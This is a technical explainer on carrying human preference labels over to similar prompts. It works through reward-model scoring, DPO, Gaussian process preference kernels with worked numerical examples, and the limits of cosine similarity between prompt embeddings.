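# Reusing preference labels on similar prompts without collecting new ones

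## What it means for a preference label to carry over to another prompt

Developers of language models find out what people want by showing them two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. Each judgement is a preference label. Users will always send more prompts than anyone can pay people to judge, so developers train a model on the labels they have and use it to rank answers to other prompts. This works only if people's preferences on the old prompts predict their preferences on the new ones. Sometimes they do, but two prompts that look almost the same can call for opposite answers.

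In an invented example, a user writes: "Tell Daniel I can't come to his dinner on Saturday." Reply A is blunt: "I can't come on Saturday." Reply B is softer: "Thank you so much for the invitation! I'm sorry to miss it, I already have plans on Saturday, but I'd love to see you soon." Ten annotators read both, and eight prefer B. Other users will want to turn down a wedding invitation or a job interview, or will ask in Korean, and nobody has compared replies to those prompts.

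### Scores, embeddings and kernels

A reward model turns labels into scores. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y), and its developers train it so that the responses people preferred get the higher numbers. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(B preferred to A, given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, B) − r(x, A)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 1.4 gives about 0.80, which matches eight out of ten annotators preferring the higher-scored response. Training adjusts the scores to make the collected labels as probable as possible.

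Developers can also skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains the language model on the labels and scores a response from the model's output probabilities as β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives to response y on prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a fixed reference model (normally the same model before this training), and β sets how strongly training keeps the trained model close to the reference model. A scoring rule like this is called an implicit reward model.

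A label on one prompt can affect the score on another when both prompts share the same scoring weights. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) describe a simple version of this mechanism in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*. A fixed map, typically a language model with its last layer removed, turns the prompt and response together into a list of numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, with the same weights for all prompts. A label about Daniel's dinner changes these weights, and so changes the score of every other reply whose numbers resemble those of A or B.

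Such a list of numbers is called an embedding, and it is computed from a text so that texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A kernel goes further and specifies how strongly the value at one input should inform the value at another. For preferences, it has to relate pairs of responses, because each label is about a pair. Cosine similarity is calculated without any human preferences, so a high value is only a reason to consider reusing a label.

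### Four ways for a second prompt to be near the first

Annotators fill in a lot that the prompt leaves out. Who is Daniel? How well does the user know him? Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, treat the prompt as a partial statement of what the user intends, and write the preference at a prompt as an average over the contexts that would complete it:

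Δ(x) = Σ p(z | x) · Δ(x, z), summed over the contexts z

Δ(x, z) is how much better B is than A in context z, and p(z | x) is how likely that context is, given the prompt. As a made-up example, suppose B is better by 2 if Daniel is an acquaintance, and worse by 1 if he is a close friend who would find the politeness strange. Annotators who think "acquaintance" is 80% likely get 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, and prefer B. If the prompt changes to "my old friend Daniel" and the probabilities swap, the result is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, so they prefer A even though the replies are the same.

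Pitis and colleagues point out that standard training on human preferences does not optimize exactly this average, but it still gives a good condition for reusing labels. A label carries over when the gap keeps its sign on the new prompt. The sign can flip because the likely contexts change, or because the two replies compare differently within a context.

A paraphrase of the prompt might be "Let Daniel know I won't make it to dinner on Saturday." The label carries over if the rewording doesn't change how the reader understands the situation. Usually it doesn't, though "break it to Daniel" would hint that he is going to be upset. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *reWordBench* by requiring a reward model to rank two responses as before when a rewriting preserves the meaning of the prompt and both responses. They require the ranking to stay the same, but not the scores,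 because a change of style can justifiably lower both scores.

Reward models often fail to carry a preference over to a reworded prompt, even where the label plainly still applies. When Wu and colleagues paraphrased the test items, a reward model with ordinary training lost 5 percentage points of accuracy on chat prompts and almost 12 on safety prompts. Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models in *RMGAP*, and the one with the best pairwise accuracy ranked four responses identically across three phrasings in only 57.95% of cases. This measure is harsh because swapping two nearly equal responses counts as a failure. But the result does mean that a label can hold for a new prompt without the model applying it there, and someone who reuses labels needs both to be true.

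The new prompt may ask for **the same task with other details**, such as "Tell the recruiter I'm not coming to the interview on Tuesday." Neither A nor B answers this prompt, so the label cannot carry over directly. The preference for the softened version over the blunt one might carry over, but a person or a model first has to write a new pair of responses. The label then holds if the preference did not depend on the details that changed. Changing the dinner invitation to a lunch invitation is presumably fine, but changing it to the fifth invitation from a man the user has asked to stop writing is not.

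Zhou and Li built their benchmark around prompt details that change which response is best. For each of 1,097 tasks, they generated four responses in different styles, then wrote a prompt to suit each response, using language models for both steps. One task is to define armed robbery. A terse, formal answer is best when the user wants a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one is best when the user is explaining the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. The best model chose correctly in 69.97% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers checked only a fifth of the items by hand. The result is decent evidence that reward models miss needs stated outright in the prompt, but much weaker evidence about how often the details real users give reverse a preference.

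Suppose the user asks the same question in Korean, and a translator puts replies A and B into Korean too. The label carries over only if the translation preserves the difference between the replies. It might not, because Korean verb endings mark politeness and the translator has to pick a level for A that the English never specified. Korean readers must also weigh bluntness against warmth roughly as the original annotators did.

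Researchers have mostly tested the former. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) machine-translated English questions and answers from Reddit into Korean, Thai and Chinese, keeping the original preference labels. Their method, which brings the embeddings of the two languages closer together, raised average accuracy on the translated data from 0.621 to 0.661. No Korean readers voted, so Wu and Choudhury had to assume that they would agree with the original labels. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) gives more direct evidence about readers. Human judges compared outputs in the target language and generally preferred those of a model aligned with a reward model from another language to those of an unaligned one. But beating an unaligned model is a fairly low bar, and a transferred reward model can do so while getting many individual labels wrong.

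A preference label can be wrong for an identical prompt, whose cosine similarity with the original is exactly 1, if the social setting is different. This Daniel may be the user's manager, or the user may live somewhere with different manners about refusing. Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who calls a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. They think that many, perhaps most, preference labels are non-basic. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the user lives. A non-basic label holds in a new setting only if whatever the judgement depended on is the same in both settings.

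They also generated a dataset of more than 20,000 judgements, paired so that the preference between the same two responses to the same prompt reverses when the stated context changes. Without the context, neither response is the right answer, so an embedding of the prompt alone can't determine which one is preferred. A system needs information from outside the prompt to distinguish the contexts, such as a user profile or the operator's instructions. Where whole cultures differ, errors from lacking this information will be systematic.

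Annotators can disagree even on the original prompt. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement rates as low as about 65% between annotators who judge the same pair. Some of the disagreement is carelessness, and some probably arises because annotators imagine Daniel differently. If a second annotator would have reversed a label, it is a poor choice for reuse on another prompt.

### Labels fix gaps, not levels

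Suppose a reward model gives B a score of 2.0 and A a score of 0.6. Add 5 to both. The gap is still 1.4, the Bradley–Terry probability is still 0.80, and no label on this prompt could ever reveal the change. In general, replace r(x, y) with

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

where c(x) is any number that depends on the prompt alone, and every comparison within every prompt comes out as before. That number is the prompt offset. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions which differ only in this way imply the same preferences, and that they also lead to the same best policy in the usual training setup. For training a chatbot, then, the offset is harmless.

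*ResponseRank* (2025) explains why Bradley–Terry scores can be shifted by a different constant for each prompt. When enough comparisons link all the items in a fixed set, their scores are determined up to a single constant. Preference data has no such links between prompts, because annotators aren't asked whether a reply to Daniel is better than a soup recipe.

Reused labels should therefore carry over the gap between two scores, never a single score. Suppose a second invitation prompt has the same true gap of 1.4 but a higher offset, so that its softened reply scores 4.4 and its blunt one 3.0. Someone who takes the softened score from the first prompt (2.0) and the blunt score from the second (3.0) gets a gap of −1.0 and concludes that people prefer bluntness, even though the softened reply scores higher on both prompts. The offset also matters to anyone who keeps the highest-scoring responses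 from a large pool of prompts, which *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examines.

In practice, score levels can be partly predicted from the prompt. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear model to prompt embeddings to predict the average score that a language model's responses would earn. For one reward model, it explained between 46% and 59% of the variation on unseen prompts. The researchers speculate that reward models move towards a common scale because they are trained on many prompts with only a few responses each. But within-prompt labels do not guarantee this regularity.

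### Responses, and the models that wrote them

Suppose model M wrote the blunt reply, A, and model N wrote the softened reply, B. The annotators' preference for B can then mean either that the softened text beats the blunt text or that N beats M. Datasets for model routing (deciding which language model should handle a query) use the second meaning. Hasanaliyev and colleagues describe the format of these datasets as a prompt, a winning model and a losing model.

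Carrying "softened beats blunt" over to the recruiter prompt requires a pair of replies that differ in that way. "N beats M" can be carried over without any replies, but only if N would write the better one again, and N's tactful reply about Saturday's dinner may have been a lucky sample. For this reason, Hasanaliyev and colleagues rate a model at a prompt by its expected reward, the average score over many responses it might give. If N is simply the stronger model, "N beats M" will also hold on unrelated prompts, such as those about algebra or tax law, and a method that matches similar prompts will appear to work even though the similarity made no difference.

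### What "without new labels" allows

Reusing labels without collecting new ones rules out only fresh human judgements on the new prompts. Researchers can still train and test with the old labels, unlabelled prompts from the new domain, any responses a model generates for them, and models that other people have already trained. A typical method, from Wu and Choudhury, takes labelled comparisons from the old domain and unlabelled prompts and responses from the new one. Some researchers set themselves a stricter rule. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses no examples from the new domain, labelled or not, to train the reward models or to produce their training labels.

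Using a model's guesses about which reply people would prefer is allowed, but adding ten thousand of them to the dataset adds no human judgement. A borrowed reward model is also allowed, but it was trained on other people's labels, perhaps for prompts very similar to the new ones, which can inflate test results. A colleague who looks through fifty new prompts and marks the better reply to each is producing new labels, even if the process feels informal.

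With those rules, someone who holds the labels on Daniel's dinner has to start by choosing a similarity measure and checking that prompts it places close together share preferences. They then transfer the labels by kernel, by nearest neighbours or by training a reward model. Next, they look for places where the transfer fails, above all where a small change in wording or an unstated setting reverses the preference. They then test the transfer on old labels held back from training. This test is commonly scored by accuracy, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines as the share of unseen comparisons that the model ranks as people did, with ties counting half. Finally, they decide for each group of new prompts whether to rely on the transferred preference, leave it out, or pay people to judge.

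## Calculating how far a label carries with a kernel

Annotators preferred the softened reply to the blunt one when the user wanted to skip Daniel's dinner. A Gaussian process estimates how much that preference should count when another user wants to turn down a wedding invitation. It predicts the gap between the two replies' scores on the new prompt and gives a variance for that prediction. An ordinary reward model gives only the scores, even when the prompt resembles nothing people have judged.

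### From a prior to a prediction

*Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) introduced the method for comparisons. Here an item is a prompt x together with a response y, and f(x, y) is its unknown score.

The calculation starts from a prior under which the scores of any set of items follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The kernel k supplies the covariances, so it contains all the assumptions about how preferences carry over between items. If k is large for two items, a high score for one makes a high score for the other more likely.

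The likelihood then gives the probability of a label, given the scores. In Chu and Ghahramani's model, an annotator perceives each score with some Gaussian error and picks the reply that seems better:

P(B preferred to A, given x) = Φ([f(x, B) − f(x, A)] / (√2 σ))

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and σ is the size of the error. The curve is close to the Bradley–Terry curve, whose logistic form comes from assuming that errors follow a Gumbel distribution instead, as Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) explain in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*.

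Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into a posterior, which is awkward to compute because it is not Gaussian. A comparison mostly reveals the sign of a gap, so it removes much of the prior's probability on one side of zero. Laplace's method approximates the posterior with a Gaussian centered at its peak and matches the curvature there. Expectation propagation replaces each label's likelihood with a Gaussian and refines these Gaussians one at a time.

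Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used people's comparisons to teach a robot to play mini-golf. They chose Laplace's method because it is fast, although they acknowledge that expectation propagation is more accurate. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, compared both methods with the results of extensive random sampling and favoured expectation propagation. Benavoli and Azzimonti object to both methods because they approximate the posterior with a symmetric Gaussian, while the true posterior for comparisons is skewed. They sample from the skewed distribution instead.

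For a new pair of replies, the posterior gives a mean μ and a variance v for the gap. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rescale the scores so that √2 σ = 1. The predicted probability of a preference is then approximately

Φ(μ / √(v + 1))

A predicted gap of 1.4 with no variance gives a probability of 0.92. With a variance of 3, the same gap gives only 0.76.

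In a small example from Benavoli and Azzimonti, a simulated person, Alice, compares room temperatures. After 19 comparisons, none of which involves 18 degrees, the model's prediction of whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18 is still uncertain. After 40 comparisons, the model predicts with near certainty that she does, although she has still never compared those two. Someone with a limited label set wants this kind of transfer. But temperature is a single number, and 40 comparisons cover the range from 10 to 25 degrees fairly well, while no affordable label set covers the space of possible prompts like that.

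### How the prompt enters the kernel

Since labels fix only gaps, it is simpler to model the gap directly. Write u and v for the two items in one comparison, and u′ and v′ for the two in another. The covariance between the gaps f(u) − f(v) and f(u′) − f(v′) follows from multiplying out the brackets. Houlsby and colleagues call the result the preference kernel:

k_pref((u, v), (u′, v′)) = k(u, u′) + k(v, v′) − k(u, v′) − k(v, u′)

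The first two terms measure how closely the replies match in their given order, and the last two measure how closely each pair's first reply matches the other pair's second. Swapping u and v changes the sign of the covariance, as it should, because "B beats A" and "A loses to B" are the same label.

Working with gaps also removes the prompt offset. Bıyık and colleagues, who had to remove a constant too, fixed the score of one arbitrary point at zero. That is enough for a single robot task, but using gaps removes the offsets of thousands of prompts at once.

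Now split each item into its prompt and its response. Suppose k_P measures the similarity of prompts and k_R the similarity of responses. The obvious way to combine them is to add:

k((x, y), (x′, y′)) = k_P(x, x′) + k_R(y, y′)

Put this into the preference kernel, with replies B and A at prompt x and replies B′ and A′ at prompt x′. The term k_P(x, x′) appears four times, twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, and it cancels. What is left is

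k_R(B, B′) + k_R(A, A′) − k_R(B, A′) − k_R(A, B′)

The prompts have dropped out of the calculation, so a label on Daniel's dinner now counts as much for a prompt about tax law as for one about a wedding, provided that the replies differ in the same way. This is because adding the kernels amounts to assuming that each score is a prompt offset plus a response value that is the same for every prompt. Even an excellent prompt embedding in this kernel would not change any predicted preference.

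Multiplying the two similarities avoids the problem:

k((x, y), (x′, y′)) = k_P(x, x′) · k_R(y, y′)

Now k_P(x, x′) is a common factor of all four terms, so the covariance is the prompt similarity times the expression above. Suppose the same two response types recur at both prompts, one softened and one blunt, and that k_P is 1 between a prompt and itself. The gap then has the same prior variance at both prompts, and dividing the covariance by it leaves

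correlation between the two preferences = k_P(x, x′) = s

The correlation between the preferences at two prompts equals the prompts' similarity. If each response has similarity 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other, the prior variance of the gap is 1 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, the value used in the example below.

A new prompt rarely has the same two replies. Suppose the softened refusals to Daniel and to the recruiter have a similarity of 0.8, as do the two blunt ones, and each softened refusal has a similarity of 0.4 with the other prompt's blunt one. The expression is then 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.8, and the correlation drops to 0.8s. If the recruiter's two replies differ in length instead of warmth, the correlation may be close to zero, however similar the prompts are.

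Some preferences, such as a preference for replies that are not garbled, hold for almost all prompts. A weighted mixture of the response kernel and the product kernel can represent them. If the response kernel has weight w, the correlation between two prompts for recurring response types is w + (1 − w)s, so it never falls below w. The weight should be estimated from the labels, because a high w makes every label look widely reusable.

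### One label, then a conflicting one

The calculation is easiest to follow if the label is a noisy measurement of the gap instead of a vote. *Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes* (2011) similarly used continuous numbers for people's answers to comparisons. Its method learned faster from these answers than from binary choices, and this seemed to hold even when people were inconsistent.

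Let the label be 1, meaning that people prefer the softened reply by one unit. The prior variance of the gap is 1, and the variance of the noise in the label is 0.25. For a new prompt with similarity s to the labelled one, the standard formulas give

predicted gap = s · 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8s

variance = 1 − s² / (1 + 0.25) = 1 − 0.8s²

On the labelled prompt itself (s = 1), the predicted gap is 0.8. It is less than 1 because the label is noisy and the prior mean is 0.

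A real label is usually a vote rather than a number. Ryzhov (2026), in *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning*, gives formulas for the mean and variance after a single yes-or-no comparison. With the same prior and noise, the mean is about 0.71s and the variance is about 1 − 0.51s². To show how much the difference matters, the table gives the results for the numerical label, then the chance that the softened reply is truly better at the new prompt when the label is treated as a number and as a vote.

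| Prompt similarity s | Predicted gap | Variance | Chance softened is better, numerical label | Chance softened is better, single vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.352 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.992 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

At a similarity of 0.1, the label adds almost no information, and the variance is close to its prior value of 1. At 0.9, treating a vote as a number predicts a similar gap but with too much confidence. This shortcut is easier to justify when many annotators judged the same pair, because the share of votes then gives some information about the size of the gap.

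Now suppose that a second labelled prompt mentions "my old friend Daniel", and that people preferred the blunt reply there. Its label is −1. The two labelled prompts have a similarity of 0.8, and the new prompt has a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.8 to the second. For two such labels, the predicted gap is

(0.9 − 0.8) / (1.25 − 0.8) = 0.22

One conflicting label has cut the predicted gap from 0.72 to 0.22, but it has also lowered the variance from 0.352 to 0.284. If the second label had agreed with the first, the predicted gap would have been 0.83 and the variance would still have been 0.284, because the variance formula for numerical labels contains the similarities and the noise but not the labels. For votes, Ryzhov's formula does include the labels, but every comparison still lowers the variance.

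So a low variance shows that there are labels nearby, but not whether they agree. Suppose a new prompt has a similarity of 0.9 to both of these labelled prompts. The predicted gap is 0 and the variance is 0.21, so the model predicts with fairly low uncertainty that people have no strong preference there. That may be true, but if the new prompt doesn't say whether Daniel is an acquaintance or an old friend, readers may have strong preferences in opposite directions. If the prompt does say, but in words that barely change the embedding, the prediction is wrong despite its low variance.

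A prediction near 50% can mean either that nearby labels cancel out or that there are none. Houlsby and colleagues distinguish these cases when choosing which comparison to ask about next. They look for pairs where the overall prediction is uncertain but each plausible score function makes a confident prediction. Nearby labels that cancel out do not produce this pattern, because the plausible score functions then mostly agree that the two scores are close.

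Labels that share a response can also share errors. Ranking four replies yields six comparisons, and if the annotator misreads one reply, the mistake affects three of them. A dataset of rankings split into pairs therefore has fewer independent labels than rows. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated 80 comparisons with shared errors of this kind. The model that treated the errors as independent fitted the noise, recovered the wrong preferences and underestimated the uncertainty in them.

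### Choosing the length scale

So far s has been given. In practice, someone has to turn the distance between two prompt embeddings into a similarity, and a common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k_P(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²))

x and x′ are the embeddings, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. Embeddings are commonly scaled to length 1. The squared distance then equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where cos θ is the cosine similarity, and the kernel becomes exp(−(1 − cos θ)/ℓ²). The table applies this to three invented prompts.

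| New prompt, and its cosine similarity to the dinner prompt | ℓ = 0.1 | ℓ = 0.5 | ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase (0.95) | 0.007 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| The recruiter prompt (0.70) | 0.000 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| A soup recipe (0.20) | 0.000 | 0.04 | 0.91 |

At ℓ = 0.1, the label has almost no effect even on a paraphrase. A model with too short a length scale fits its own labels very well but predicts about 50% for everything else, with a variance close to the prior's. At ℓ = 3, the label has almost its full effect on the soup recipe, much as if the two kernels had been added instead of multiplied. A model with too long a length scale predicts nearly the same preference at every prompt. It can only account for conflicts between neighbouring labels as annotator error, so an unusually large fitted noise variance is a warning sign that the scale is too long.

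An RBF kernel is never negative. With the product kernel and recurring response types, a label can therefore support the same preference at another prompt or have no effect there, but it can never be evidence for the opposite preference. If the preference reverses between two settings, the model can learn this only from a label in the setting where it is reversed, unless the kernel has another input, such as a culture term, that separates the two settings.

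The usual way to choose ℓ is to maximize the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model, with a given ℓ, assigned to the observed labels before seeing them. For numerical labels y it is the density of a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K + σ²I, evaluated at y. K holds the kernel value for every pair of labels, σ² is now the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. Its logarithm has two parts that depend on ℓ:

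−½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + σ²I)

The first part penalizes a scale that makes the observed labels unlikely, and the second penalizes a scale flexible enough to fit almost any labels.

Two labelled prompts are enough to show how this works. Suppose the noise variance is still 0.25, and the prompts have a similarity of 0.9 under a long scale and 0.1 under a short one. If both labels are 1, they are about 1.9 times as probable under the long scale as under the short one. If one is 1 and the other is −1, they are about five times as probable under the short scale as under the long one. Disagreement between neighbouring prompts is therefore stronger evidence about the scale than agreement. Fitting the scale to a whole dataset weighs all such pairs together.

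For votes, the marginal likelihood is an integral with no convenient solution, so Benavoli and Azzimonti approximate it with Laplace's method. If the developers removed near-duplicate prompts before collecting labels, no two labelled prompts lie close together, and the fit has little data at short distances. Applying the fitted ℓ to near-identical prompts is then extrapolation, and those are the prompts to which people most want to carry labels. Calculating the integral more accurately would not fix this.

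A single ℓ also treats all directions in the embedding space alike. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a kernel with a separate length scale for each dimension, so that a small difference in an important dimension can reduce the correlation between two inputs more than a large difference in another. This is practical for temperatures or golf swings, but a prompt embedding often has hundreds of dimensions, and a few thousand labels are unlikely to determine hundreds of length scales. How well labels carry over to similar prompts therefore depends mostly on the choice of embedding, which the next section covers.

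### The cost with many labels

The formulas require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every label. According to Benavoli and Azzimonti, the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of labels, and the memory grows with the square. A matrix for a thousand labels has a million entries and takes about 8 megabytes at eight bytes per entry. A matrix for a hundred thousand labels has ten billion entries and takes about 80 gigabytes. Inverting it takes about a million times as much arithmetic.

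The established way to reduce computing time is to pass the information in the labels through a much smaller set of representative points, called inducing points. The time then grows only in proportion to the number of labels, but the predictions lose some detail. If two prompts nearly coincide but have opposite labels, and both share the same nearest inducing point, the difference between them can disappear from the predictions.

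Ryzhov studies a different shortcut that processes one comparison at a time. After each comparison, the method computes the exact posterior mean and covariance for that single update. It then approximates the posterior as a Gaussian process with this mean and covariance, and uses it as the prior for the next comparison. Each step has a closed form and takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary Gaussian process regression. The user doesn't have to refit the whole model whenever a new comparison arrives, but the method doesn't shrink a very large kernel matrix.

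Every step builds on an approximation that is already slightly wrong, but Ryzhov proves that the errors need not add up and that the estimates can still converge, a result he calls surprising. In one of his examples, the bound on the gap between the chosen option and the best one shrinks as n^(−1/4) with n comparisons and as n^(−3/8) with n numerical measurements. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, or a little over six times as many measurements.

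The proof does not cover a fixed set of labels on text, though. It relies on a procedure that chooses each comparison and sometimes replaces the proposed pair with two closer points on the line between them, which limits the error. Someone with an existing dataset can't choose the pairs, and there is no obvious text halfway between two replies. Ryzhov's experiments used difficult mathematical test functions. The update formulas still apply to old labels, but it would be wise to process the labels in several orders and check whether the predictions change.

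### DPO-Kernels does not link prompts

A reader searching for kernels in preference training will soon find DPO-Kernels. It sounds like Direct Preference Optimization with the kind of kernel described above, but Das, Trivedy and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantically-Aware, Kernel-Enhanced, and Divergence-Rich Paradigm for Direct Preference Optimization*, use kernels for something else. Their method maximizes, on average over the training comparisons,

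κ[ log(π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x)) + γ log(sim(x, y⁺) / sim(x, y⁻)) ]

minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Here y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, sim is shorthand for the similarity between the embeddings of a prompt and a response, γ is a weight, and κ is the kernel. Only one prompt appears in the formula. The similarity it uses is between that prompt and its own two responses.

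In the RBF version, κ takes a single number, such as the log ratio of the two probabilities, and returns exp(−(log ratio)²/(2σ²)). Because it takes only one number, κ can reshape the training objective but can't determine how strongly one input should inform another. As printed, the expression is also largest when the model assigns both responses equal probability, which is not the aim of preference training, so the code presumably differs from the formula.

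When Das and colleagues write out their mixture of several kernels for the training objective, its embedding terms compare the prompt's embedding with the embedding of one of its responses. They also write the mixture as K(x, x′), which looks like a comparison of two prompts and so seems to contradict this reading, but the x′ is generic notation.

A Gaussian process with m labels uses m² kernel values, one for every pair of labels, whereas each term in the DPO-Kernels objective involves only one label. Labels still affect other prompts through the shared weights, as they do in ordinary Direct Preference Optimization. The neural tangent kernel describes this effect, but it comes from the network's gradients, not from anything that Das and colleagues add. They report better results than standard training on 12 datasets, with the mixture of kernels requiring three to four times as much computation.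 Those results may be sound, but they are not evidence that a kernel carried labels between prompts.

In the version for image generators, *A Benchmark for Text-to-Image Alignment and Kernelized Direct Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Borah and colleagues (2025) explicitly claim that their kernels give continuity across near-identical prompts "without relabeling", using "traditional" and "religious" attire as the example. Their training objective again compares each prompt only with its own outputs. On held-out prompts, their best variant lowered one image generator's toxicity score to 0.12, compared with 0.19 for an existing preference-training method. That average doesn't measure whether the generator treated near-identical prompts consistently, or whether it should have.

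Some kernels do connect different prompts, but they model a simpler quantity. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. It uses an RBF kernel over the embeddings of all training prompts to model how likely the current model is to succeed on each, then uses results from the prompts in one batch to update the estimates for the rest. A success rate is one number per prompt, so it needs no response kernel and nothing cancels.

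*Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Mehta, Neopane and colleagues, 2023) deals more directly with preferences. Motivated by the cost of human feedback on language models, it lets the learner choose the contexts in which to request comparisons. This worked better in the paper's experiments than picking contexts at random. The method decides where to collect new labels, so it helps only once reuse has reached its limit and there is money for more judgements.

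## Choosing a similarity measure and checking it against existing labels

The kernels in the previous section rely on a given distance between prompt embeddings. That distance reflects similarity in meaning, but reusing labels requires prompts on which people would make the same choice. Prompts with similar meanings often meet this requirement, because people who want the same kind of answer tend to describe their situation in similar words, but ordinary embedding training does not guarantee it.

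Cosine similarity treats all directions in the embedding space alike. If a reward model is a weighted sum of embedding dimensions, two items can be very close together and still differ in the direction that decides the preference. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) assume this kind of weighted sum when they choose which comparisons to send to annotators, but they decline to treat the cosine between two responses as a measure of how much they differ in quality.

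### What a cosine value depends on

Cosine values can depend on arbitrary details of training, as Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed for recommender systems in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* These systems predict a user's interest in an item by taking the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. If the user's vector is (2, 1) and two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the predicted interests are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying the first dimension of every item vector by 3 and dividing the first dimension of every user vector by 3 leaves the predictions unchanged but raises the cosine to 0.8. If the training objective depends only on the predictions, both versions are equally good solutions.

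Steck and colleagues proved this for linear models and illustrated it with simulated data. They expect deep networks to have similar problems but did not test any. Even in their linear models, a different penalty on the vectors made the cosines unique. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the ambiguity disappears if training forces every vector to length 1, as is common for sentence embeddings. That makes an off-the-shelf sentence embedding a safer choice than vectors taken from inside a language model or reward model, which aren't trained for cosine comparisons. Scaling those vectors to length 1 afterwards doesn't remove the distortion.

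Even well-trained embedding models put similarity on different scales. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared six models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. All six ranked the pairs in much the same order as people did. But pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 out of 1 with one model and 0.189 with another. A cut-off of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one model and 84.5% with another. A cut-off that worked with one model is therefore a poor guide for a different one.

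Text length can also affect cosine similarity, so two prompts with long pasted documents might look similar partly because both are long. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cites findings that embeddings move closer together as texts get longer, and that word frequency distorts cosine similarity.

### Lookalikes, and distant prompts that share a preference

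Small edits can reverse a prompt's meaning while barely changing its embedding. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the instructions "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug". Frias was auditing a deployed component that used embeddings to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed meaning. The component missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test. It did worst on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", and on changed quantities.

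According to Frias, this happens because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but replace nearly all the words when they paraphrase it. On a scale from 0 to 1, word overlap with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for faithful paraphrases. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best embeddings scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of cases. So those embeddings contain information about reversals, but in ordinary text the difference in wording outweighs it. These percentages are rough because the tests had only ten pairs per condition, all written within one project.

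Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, ran a larger test by negating sentences from a standard similarity dataset. The models placed the first sentence of a pair closer to the second than to its own negation in 77% of cases when people had rated the pair nearly equivalent, but only about half the time when they had rated it roughly equivalent. A negated prompt can therefore score about as similar to the original as a loose paraphrase does.

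Some changes in meaning may be harder for embedding models to detect than negation. Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, tested whether models place an English text closer to its translation than to a minimally altered version of the same text. The models handled added negations better than antonyms or swaps of who did what to whom. On one dataset, performance was 16% lower for paragraphs with one altered sentence than for single sentences. This is a concern for real prompts, which can contain one decisive word among several paragraphs of background.

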